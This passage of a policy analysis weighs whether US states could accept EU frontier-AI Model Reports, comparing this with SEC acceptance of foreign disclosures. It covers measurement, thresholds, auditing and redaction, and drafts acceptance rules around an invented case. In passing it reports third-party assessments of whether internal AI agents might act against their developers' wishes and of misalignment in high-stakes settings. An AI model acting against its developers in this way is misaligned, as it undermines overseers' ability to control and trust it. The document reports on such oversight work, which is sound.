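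By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a frontier AI law that the states could designate. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which opens with a title on frontier AI. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, senators were negotiating another draft, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state laws.

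Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses weaken the case for finding that a future federal law implicitly overrides state rules, because developers could comply with both. But the clauses can't protect the state reporting laws if Congress expressly overrides them. The states would then have no requirements left to replace and no penalties to enforce.

### No clause for foreign reports

All three clauses refer only to federal standards, so none lets a state agency designate the EU Code. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have come closer to accepting foreign rules. It would have protected developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. If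 it had already produced a substantially similar protocol, it could instead agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

The bill would also have accepted compliance with a substantially similar framework from another state. Read literally, it would have let a developer rely on EU rules without publishing a transparency report in Illinois, even though the Model Report goes mainly to the AI Office. It would also have limited liability for developers that followed those rules, whereas the SEC kept full American liability when it accepted Canadian documents. The law that Illinois enacted in July has neither the EU option nor the protection from liability.

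The existing rules leave more room for shared standards than for foreign reports. All three states require developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards, and under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on such standards where they cover its provisions. California's Department of Technology must also consider international thresholds when it recommends updates to the state law's main definitions, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027.

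## Where AI reports differ from securities disclosure

Regulators that accepted foreign disclosure documents could rely on written accounting standards, an auditing profession, and investors who could sell their shares or sue. AI reports have weaker versions of these or none. Supporters of the comparison reply that American companies also lacked some of them when Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933.

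The Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project bases its work on this argument. Its co-director O'Reilly (2025) recalls in *One Year Later* that after the crash of 1929, a private association of accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" drawn from methods businesses already used. Congress made companies report in a standard format but left the details to the accountants, and the FASB took over the work only in 1973. Banks and people buying companies came to ask for the same accounts. O'Reilly wants AI developers to pool the measurements they already use to run their systems, agree on how to report them, and let auditors check them.

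This history is good evidence that a government can require reports before experts agree on a standard, but it is weaker support for accepting foreign reports. The SEC did not drop the reconciliation requirement for IFRS accounts until 74 years after the Securities Act, when it had two developed sets of standards to compare. It relaxed its rules for foreign issuers as early as 1935, but few of them had shares on American exchanges then. By contrast, if the EU accepted American AI reports, it would be relying on them for most of the leading developers.

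### No common way to measure danger

In 2007 the SEC could specify which text of IFRS it was accepting, and auditors could confirm that a company had followed it. The EU also had written standards to compare when it judged equivalence. No body like the IASB sets accepted standards for measuring how dangerous an AI model is, so developers largely choose their own tests.

That choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 30% of its attempts. If a developer lets it try ten times, and each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore accurately report 30% and 97%.

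Even specialists with unusual access get a wide range of estimates. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests frontier models, estimated how much faster the developer Anthropic was improving its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis used an index combining many benchmarks and found that scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. That range runs from little change to a year's progress in about four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

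Developers and regulators can also disagree about how much computing a model's training used, which helps decide whether the state laws apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and whether it should include failed training runs that have to be restarted. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data. The model exceeds the states' threshold of 10²⁶ only if both count, so two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether it is covered.

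The AI Disclosures Project has run into this difficulty, conceding in a foreword to O'Reilly's essay that it "didn't get very far initially" because a standard language was so hard to create. It now pays more attention to the logs and dashboards that companies use to monitor their own systems. Accountants in the 1930s could choose among methods that businesses had long used, whereas AI researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are worrying and how to measure them.

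Regulators cannot yet closely copy the SEC's 2007 decision to accept IFRS, because AI reports have no common standard to accept. But a standard can be useful before it is complete. The SEC accepted IFRS even though it had no full standard for insurance contracts or mineral exploration. Developers could agree on how to run and report simulated break-ins long before they agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

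### Developers choose their own thresholds

IFRS gives companies some choice of methods but doesn't let them write their own definition of profit, while AI developers write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The laws mainly require developers to explain those thresholds. Two developers can therefore each report that a model is below the developer's own threshold, even if one threshold is far stricter.

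A developer can also change a threshold between reports. The changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August include new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. When a company chooses to change an accounting policy under IFRS, it generally has to recalculate earlier figures so that investors can compare the years. California requires a developer to publish its revised framework and the reasons for the changes, but doesn't require it to report new results against the old threshold.

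The August report also shows how much can depend on wording when a result is close to a threshold. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa gives these estimates:

| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | Less than 2 times |
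| Anthropic, private report | Just below 2 times, probably an overestimate, but more than 2 was plausible |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 times |
| Most of METR's team, for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the figure roughly two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, in a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

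Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not simply false. But it left out the company's own doubt, which readers needed to judge whether any margin remained before a threshold. Investors could argue that a similar statement in a prospectus was a half-truth.

METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One problem was a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were not detailed enough.

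Securities regulators also accept some of a company's own judgments, including its initial decision about which facts are material. But courts have defined materiality, and the SEC can challenge the company's decision. If an authority accepts a foreign AI report without setting a minimum threshold of its own, it also accepts the developer's judgment of how much risk is tolerable.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the AI Disclosures Project, proposes that public companies report AI events with a material effect on their operations, customers or finances, instead of using capability thresholds. Courts and investors already know how to apply that materiality test. The test works well for an AI system that misprices loans, but less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that ability might have no financial effect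 until someone used it.

### Auditors without an established profession

AI auditing is much newer than financial auditing. When the SEC accepted IFRS accounts, it could give weight to an opinion from an auditor in Zurich because financial auditors had established methods, professional rules and reputations to protect.

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

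| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

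These commitments are voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies have to hire the auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start before there is a finished standard to check against. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". That doesn't necessarily include an opinion on whether a developer's reports are accurate, which a foreign authority would need.

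The auditor also has to be free to publish unfavorable findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a regulator could hardly rely on a system in which the client may suppress an unfavorable opinion. For the November assessment, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it worked from records and interviews and did not test Anthropic's unreleased models.

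*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) treats financial auditing as both a model and a warning. It compares system cards to financial statements, but also discusses Enron and Wirecard, whose established audit firms approved accounts that concealed huge problems. An audit profession reduces the risk of accepting a false document but does not eliminate that risk.

This gap should narrow as laws and voluntary commitments create more work for auditors. The Securities Act helped the accounting profession in the same way by requiring independent accountants to certify companies' accounts. But accountants already had methods for checking cash, debts and sales. AI auditors will soon be able to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but they will need better ways to measure risk before they can give an opinion on whether the model is safe.

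### Evidence that readers cannot see

Investors in New York can read the same annual accounts as investors in Zurich. If a Swiss analyst finds a mistake, the SEC benefits too. AI developers, by contrast, share some of their most important evidence only with regulators or chosen evaluators, so fewer people can find mistakes.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa.

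Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said they removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company's accounts can help its rivals a little, but a detailed explanation of how AI speeds up research could help them build powerful models sooner. Full publication might therefore increase the danger the report is supposed to reduce.

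Some assessments lose less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But a report can depend on non-public evidence even without marked redactions. METR noted that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on such evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

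*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving different readers different information. Developers would send details of training runs only to governments, and would share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that also contributed reports. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. For example, a developer's methods for controlling a model may reveal both how safe the model is and how the developer made it so capable.

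A host authority could use this approach if it received the complete report and could protect it. Without the complete report, it would be accepting a conclusion it could not check. Private sharing still leaves the public dependent on the authority's competence, which weakens O'Reilly's argument that markets can examine disclosures more thoroughly than a central agency. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that at least some elected officials could see the missing evidence.

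### Harm to people outside the market

Investors who distrust a prospectus can refuse to buy the shares or demand a higher return. If the prospectus is false, they may be able to sue, and the SEC kept that right in place when it accepted Canadian documents. A dangerous AI model might injure people who have never dealt with its developer, and they can't protect themselves in the same way.

Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage to people outside the company. The expected harm is $50 million. If the company is worth $20 billion, its shareholders can lose at most $20 billion, so their expected loss is at most $20 million. Even with a perfect report, investors would have a financial reason to consider less than half of the expected harm.

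Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* points out that California's law doesn't let injured people sue under it. They must rely on the attorney general to enforce it, though they may have claims under other laws. The article also questions whether disclosure can make a dangerous technology safe. California requires developers to describe their risk assessments but doesn't define an adequate assessment, and developers may release a model that fails its tests. Financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, and the article concludes that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards.

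The 2008 example somewhat overstates the weakness of disclosure, because accounting rules had let banks leave some of their risks off their balance sheets, and better disclosure might have helped. But the broader objection is sound, since a developer can honestly report a serious danger without being obliged to fix it. This is as true of domestic reports as of foreign ones. It also makes wrongly accepting a foreign report more harmful, because an authority with no power to stop a release has little protection if the report is poor.

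Strauss and colleagues have more confidence in markets. They argue that good information can lower the cost of capital for careful companies and raise it for careless ones. To bring AI into the existing system, they propose a new item on Form 8-K, the notice that American public companies file within four business days of certain important events. They want a specific requirement because, of the 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings they studied from November 2022 to September 2025, about two-thirds were positive and few discussed safety.

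Their proposal would not have covered every major developer at the time, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so they also wanted Congress to tighten the exemptions that let large companies raise billions without regular public reports. They acknowledged that no disclosure regime would fix every AI risk.

A stronger defense of AI reports is that governments can use them even if markets don't. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials need this information to design rules and respond to new dangers. Business customers and insurers can also refuse to deal with a developer whose safeguards look weak. On this view, an accepted report should be useful to the officials who must act on it, and the host authority needs enough expertise to understand it.

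Acceptance is also harder to evaluate for AI reports. Researchers could use share prices and trading costs to test the effects of the SEC's 2007 decision, but no comparable price shows whether accepting a foreign AI report has made a catastrophe more likely. Suppose acceptance doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so the authority would learn very little from a decade without a disaster, even with better standards and more auditors.

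### Few developers and no federal reviewer

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems. That is far fewer than the 146 Canadian companies that filed Form 40-F for 2023, but the total savings could be similar. Eight developers would each have to save about $1.8 million a year to match 146 companies saving $100,000 each.

There are so few frontier AI reports that an authority might not need another regulator's help. It could examine each developer directly, which would reduce the risk of relying on a weak foreign review. But developers would still have to produce several versions of the same information, and authorities would compete for the limited number of people who can judge it.

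A larger problem is that a home regulator may not have reviewed the AI report. Under the MJDS, a Canadian regulator normally reviews the prospectus before Americans can buy the shares. Most leading AI developers are American, but no federal law requires them to send their reports to a federal agency for review. California also doesn't require a state agency to approve a transparency report before the developer releases its model. If the European AI Office accepted that report in place of the European one, the Office might be the first authority to examine it closely.

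Canada had no national securities regulator when the SEC negotiated with Ontario and Quebec, which shows that a host authority can work with a state or province. But Ontario and Quebec had experienced staff who reviewed companies' documents, and Congress was not considering a law to remove their powers. A state AI office would need similar staff and a secure legal position to play the same role.

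The developer's nationality also matters less than whose rules the developer followed. When OpenAI prepares a Model Report under the EU Code, the European AI Office is the home regulator for that report, even though OpenAI is American. An American state could accept the report without waiting for a federal regulator, if the state could see the confidential parts and was satisfied with the AI Office's supervision.

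### Reports that go out of date quickly

A company's yearly accounts are useful for months because most businesses change fairly slowly. Even so, the SEC limits how old a foreign company's accounts can be when the company sells shares. If AI developers are now improving their models twice as fast as before, they make what used to be a year's progress in six months. A report that was accurate in August can be a poor guide to the models a developer is using in November.

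The laws deal with part of this problem by requiring a report for each new model, much as securities law requires a prospectus for a new offering. The prompt incident notices that Strauss and colleagues propose would help with sudden changes. But developers can use a model in their own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A foreign authority that accepted only California's public report would miss the confidential summaries about internal use.

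An authority's rules on which models to cover can become outdated too. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen outside a bill California was considering that year, which used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Much of the model's ability came from a training method that taught it to reason before answering, so training compute was a poor measure of what it could do.

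Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers as companies, perhaps identifying them by their yearly spending on AI research. An authority could then look at how a developer tests all its models, protects its secrets and guards against sabotage by its staff. These procedures usually change less often than the models, so an authority might find a framework easier to accept than a report on one model. It would still have to watch for revisions. Anthropic, for example, changed two of its thresholds between consecutive risk reports.

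## Drafting an acceptance rule for frontier AI reports

OpenAI proposed an acceptance rule before any US state had a frontier AI law. In a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that this would prevent duplication and align California with other democracies. National bodies could also run tests that a state can't, because some require sensitive information and national security expertise.

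But signing a code is weaker evidence than filing a document. A signatory might send the European AI Office a poor Model Report, and California would not have received a document to review. The SEC, by contrast, requires Canadian companies to file their Canadian prospectus with it. California's law, signed a month later, accepts only federal standards.

The Illinois bill with an EU option offered developers the same two routes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer using the federal route had to certify its agreement to the attorney general, and a false certification broke the law. The EU route required no certificate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". They disagreed about the bill's protection from lawsuits, so we can infer little about whether either company would support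 accepting foreign reports without that protection.

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) recommends a broader arrangement: mutual recognition agreements, which would let a system approved under one region's rules operate in another region with the same basic safety requirements. This doesn't fit frontier models well, because neither the EU nor the three states approve them before release, which leaves only reports to recognize.

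*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) makes the more practical proposal that regulators agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report and each apply their own safety threshold to the results. Christoph argues that developers will use the EU's format worldwide if that costs less than preparing a separate package for every country. The proposal is closer to IOSCO's common list than to acceptance, but it would make acceptance easier.

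### An invented case

The developer, state and figures in this example are invented. An American developer has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in Europe and the United States on the same day. The developer has written a 200-page Model Report for the European AI Office. In one test, the model broke into simulated computer networks in 12 of 40 attempts.

One US state has a law like California's, except that its AI agency may accept foreign reports. The developer asks the agency to accept the Model Report in place of the state's transparency report. The agency has good reason to consider this because the Model Report is much more detailed than the public summary it would otherwise get.

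The EU is the obvious place to start an acceptance rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found no binding requirement outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models.

The agency could write its rule in three ways:

| | Accept the whole document | Accept a named standard | Make a formal finding |
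|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | US–Canada system | SEC decision on IFRS | EU decision on US GAAP |
| What must exist first | Foreign rules that the agency has studied, and a working contact at the AI Office | A detailed reporting standard and qualified evaluators | A test of equivalence and evidence about how people use the reports |
| Who decides | The agency, once for all Model Reports | The agency chooses the standard, and an evaluator checks each report | The agency, after public comment |
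| What the developer files | The full Model Report, a short supplement and a public version | A report written to the standard, an evaluator's opinion and a public version | The full Model Report, a public version and any additions the finding requires |
| What the agency still checks | Eligibility, the supplement and false statements | The evaluator's independence and opinion, and false statements | Changes in foreign rules and enforcement, and false statements |
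| Main way it could fail | Nobody in Europe examines the report closely | Developers follow the format but run weak tests | The foreign rules look good, but developers don't follow them |

### Accepting the whole Model Report

> A developer meets the transparency report requirement if it gives the agency the complete Model Report it sent to the European AI Office, adds the state supplement, and publishes both with permitted redactions.

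The supplement could be about five pages long. It would contain the basic facts the state requires, such as the model's languages and restrictions on its use, and a guide to the pages that cover each of the state's catastrophic risks. It would also list any differences between the European and American releases. For example, the developer might block requests for help with cyberattacks in Europe but not in the United States. The Model Report would then describe safeguards people in the state don't have.

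The developer would still have to send the state its confidential summaries on internal use.

At first, the state would lose little by accepting the EU's choice of topics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and types of harm than any current state law. But the EU could narrow the Code later. The rule should therefore list the risks that a Model Report must cover, so that the agency automatically stops accepting reports that leave one out.

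Review is the weak point because the AI Office has a much shorter record than Ontario's securities regulator had in 1991. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026. The agency should assume that nobody has checked a report unless the AI Office confirms that it has checked it. There are so few frontier developers that the agency could read every report itself.

### Accepting a named standard

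> A developer meets the requirement if its report follows the named standard in full and includes both an unreserved statement of compliance and an unqualified opinion from an accredited evaluator.

Under this draft, the agency would have to turn the developer away today, because no suitable standard exists for it to name. Christoph notes that evaluation methods are advancing faster than formal standards. The European standards bodies are working mainly on other kinds of AI system. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluators, but not what a developer's risk assessment must contain.

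The first usable standard might therefore cover only how developers report test results. Christoph wants each summary to state which version of the model was tested, what access evaluators had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. In the hypothetical case, the agency would learn whether the 12 successes came from single attempts or from repeated attempts on the same few networks. It could then compare the result with another developer's.

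*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an international agency as a more ambitious source of standards. The agency would also monitor and inspect developers, but states could wait a long time for it.

The draft also requires evaluators whose opinions the state can trust. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, records whether each country's accreditation body has signed an international mutual recognition arrangement. Members of these arrangements accept one another's accreditations of laboratories and certifiers. The state could use these arrangements to recognize a European evaluator, once accreditation bodies have agreed methods against which to assess evaluators. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that some countries' data laws can stop foreign auditors from examining AI systems remotely.

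A standard can also be too easy to meet. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi warn against agreeing on the lowest common denominator. AI standards don't have IFRS's record of quality, so the agency should specify a dated version of any standard it accepts and approve each new version separately, even though this takes more work.

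### Accepting reports after a formal finding

> The agency may accept reports prepared under a foreign law if it finds that qualified readers would make the same decisions using them as they would using reports prepared under this state's law.

The EU's accounting test was about investors' decisions, but the main readers of frontier AI reports are officials. They might decide to question the developer, open an investigation, warn hospitals and power companies, or refuse to buy the model for state use.

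The agency could test this by giving one group of reviewers the Model Reports on 12 models and another group the state reports on the same models. If the groups made the same decision about 11 of the 12, they would have agreed 92% of the time. But with so few models, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 60%.

Finding more models would be difficult. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count probably leaves out some models, because developers don't always reveal how much computing they used. Still, only models above 10²⁶ need a state report, so there would be few pairs to compare.

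The draft also has a flaw that the accounting test mostly avoided. The two groups may disagree because the foreign report is better, with readers of the more detailed Model Report noticing dangers that the other group misses. The agency should instead ask whether readers of the Model Report miss any danger that the state report would have revealed.

The agency also should not require the EU to accept state reports in return. The EU would probably refuse, because a state summary lacks most of what the AI Office needs. The state would then lose useful information for a reason unrelated to the quality of Model Reports.

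In the invented case, the agency adopts the first draft for a trial period. The Model Report already exists, and the trial will produce some of the evidence needed for a formal finding.

### Who can use the rule, and when they must file

Eligibility should depend on what the report contains, not on whether the developer signed the Code. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed it as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, and a non-signatory might write a report that contains everything the Code requires. The agency could accept that report on the same terms as a signatory's. It could also require the developer to have filed at least one earlier Model Report on time.

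A size test like the US–Canada system's would make less sense here, because outsiders can't check the confidential parts of a Model Report, however large the developer is.

The developer should send the report to the agency on the same day it goes to the AI Office, and no later than the model's American release. A developer that releases the model in the United States two months before Europe would have to finish the Model Report early or write an ordinary state report. The same-day rule should also cover updates and any letter in which the AI Office asks for corrections. Otherwise, the state could keep relying on a report that European officials had already found inadequate.

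### Confidential passages

The agency should receive the whole report, and the public should receive a redacted version that explains the redactions. The developer could remove the techniques its model used to break into the networks, but not the fact that 12 of 40 attempts succeeded. The developer also shouldn't be able to remove its doubts about whether the model has crossed a threshold, because without them the published conclusion could mislead readers.

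The state may have to change its public records law first. The Illinois General Assembly exempted incident reports, assessments of internal use and unredacted audit reports from public records requests, but its list doesn't mention foreign Model Reports. General exemptions for trade secrets might cover some passages, though a developer is unlikely to hand over a full report on that basis. If the legislature won't add an exemption, officials could read the report at the developer's offices, but this would make it harder for them to consult outside experts.

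### A local agent and liability

The state needs its own version of Form F-X, which foreign issuers use to appoint a US agent for service of process. An American developer is easy to reach, but a European subsidiary may be responsible for the developer's Model Report, as at OpenAI.

The rule should therefore require the American developer to sign the report and adopt it as its own statement to the state. A foreign developer would appoint an agent in the state to receive legal papers. Each would name someone to answer the agency's questions within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days. The engrossed version of Illinois's law required large developers to name three contacts for official inquiries and share the cost of administering the law. A similar fee could pay for staff to read Model Reports.

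The state's penalties for false statements should apply to the whole report. California's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, which doesn't include manipulating voters. If the state copied that wording, a developer could lie in the manipulation section of an accepted report without breaking the ban. The rule could extend the ban to everything in the report and supplement.

A developer that follows the EU's requirements and the supplement in good faith shouldn't be penalized for leaving out something that neither requires, unless the omission makes another statement misleading. But accepting the developer's report shouldn't protect it from lawsuits over harm its model causes. The failed Illinois bill would have provided that protection.

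### A trial with a comparison

For the first two years, the developer would add a comparison that works like a reconciliation. It would start with results in the Model Report and restate them under the state's definitions. For cyberattacks, that means leaving out those that people direct. In the invented case, a tester guided the model in half of its attempts:

| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
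|---|---|---|---|
| As reported to the AI Office | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Less attempts guided by a tester | −20 | −9 | |
| Under the state's definition | 20 | 3 | 15% |

An official who read only the first row would overestimate how well the model attacks networks by itself, while the last row alone doesn't show how much the model helps a human attacker, which may be more urgent.

From the first day, the agency should track how many hours developers spend on the comparison, how often the comparison changes an official's decision, and how many errors the agency finds that the AI Office missed.

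The acceptance should end after three years unless the agency publishes these results and renews it. Developers would then have a reason to supply the data, since acceptance would lapse without it. Reports accepted before then would remain valid, so no developer would have to rewrite an old one. Later reviews could follow the Code's two-year review cycle. The agency should hold an early review if the EU drops a required topic or the AI Office stops examining reports.

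### How much work acceptance would save

The savings depend mainly on how much the state would otherwise require. The estimates below assume that a new page takes 10 hours to write and check, a page adapted from the Model Report takes 4 hours, and deciding what to redact takes 15 minutes per page. An ordinary state report is either a 10-page summary, which counts as new writing, or a detailed 150-page report adapted from the Model Report. With acceptance, the developer writes five new pages for each state and redacts the 200-page Model Report once. The trial comparison adds 20 new pages for each state.

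| What the law otherwise requires | Hours without acceptance | Hours with acceptance | Hours saved | Hours saved during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-page summary for one state | 100 | 100 | 0 | −200 |
| A detailed report for one state | 600 | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| Different detailed reports for five states | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 | 1,700 |

At $200 an hour, the largest saving in the table is $540,000 per model, so a developer that released four models a year would save about $2.2 million. To match the earlier illustration for Canadian companies, eight developers would each need to save less than that, $1.8 million a year.

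These figures cover only paperwork. The developer can already reuse its test results in every state. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that preparing different documents for different markets costs little compared with building the model. Acceptance would save much more if authorities began to require their own tests.

The first row is closest to current law. California, New York and Illinois require only summaries, and one text can largely serve all three. The developer in the invented case would therefore save nothing and would do extra work during the trial. The state would gain the most, because it would receive a full report instead of a summary. The state might have to shorten the comparison, or limit it to results close to a threshold, to persuade developers to take part now.
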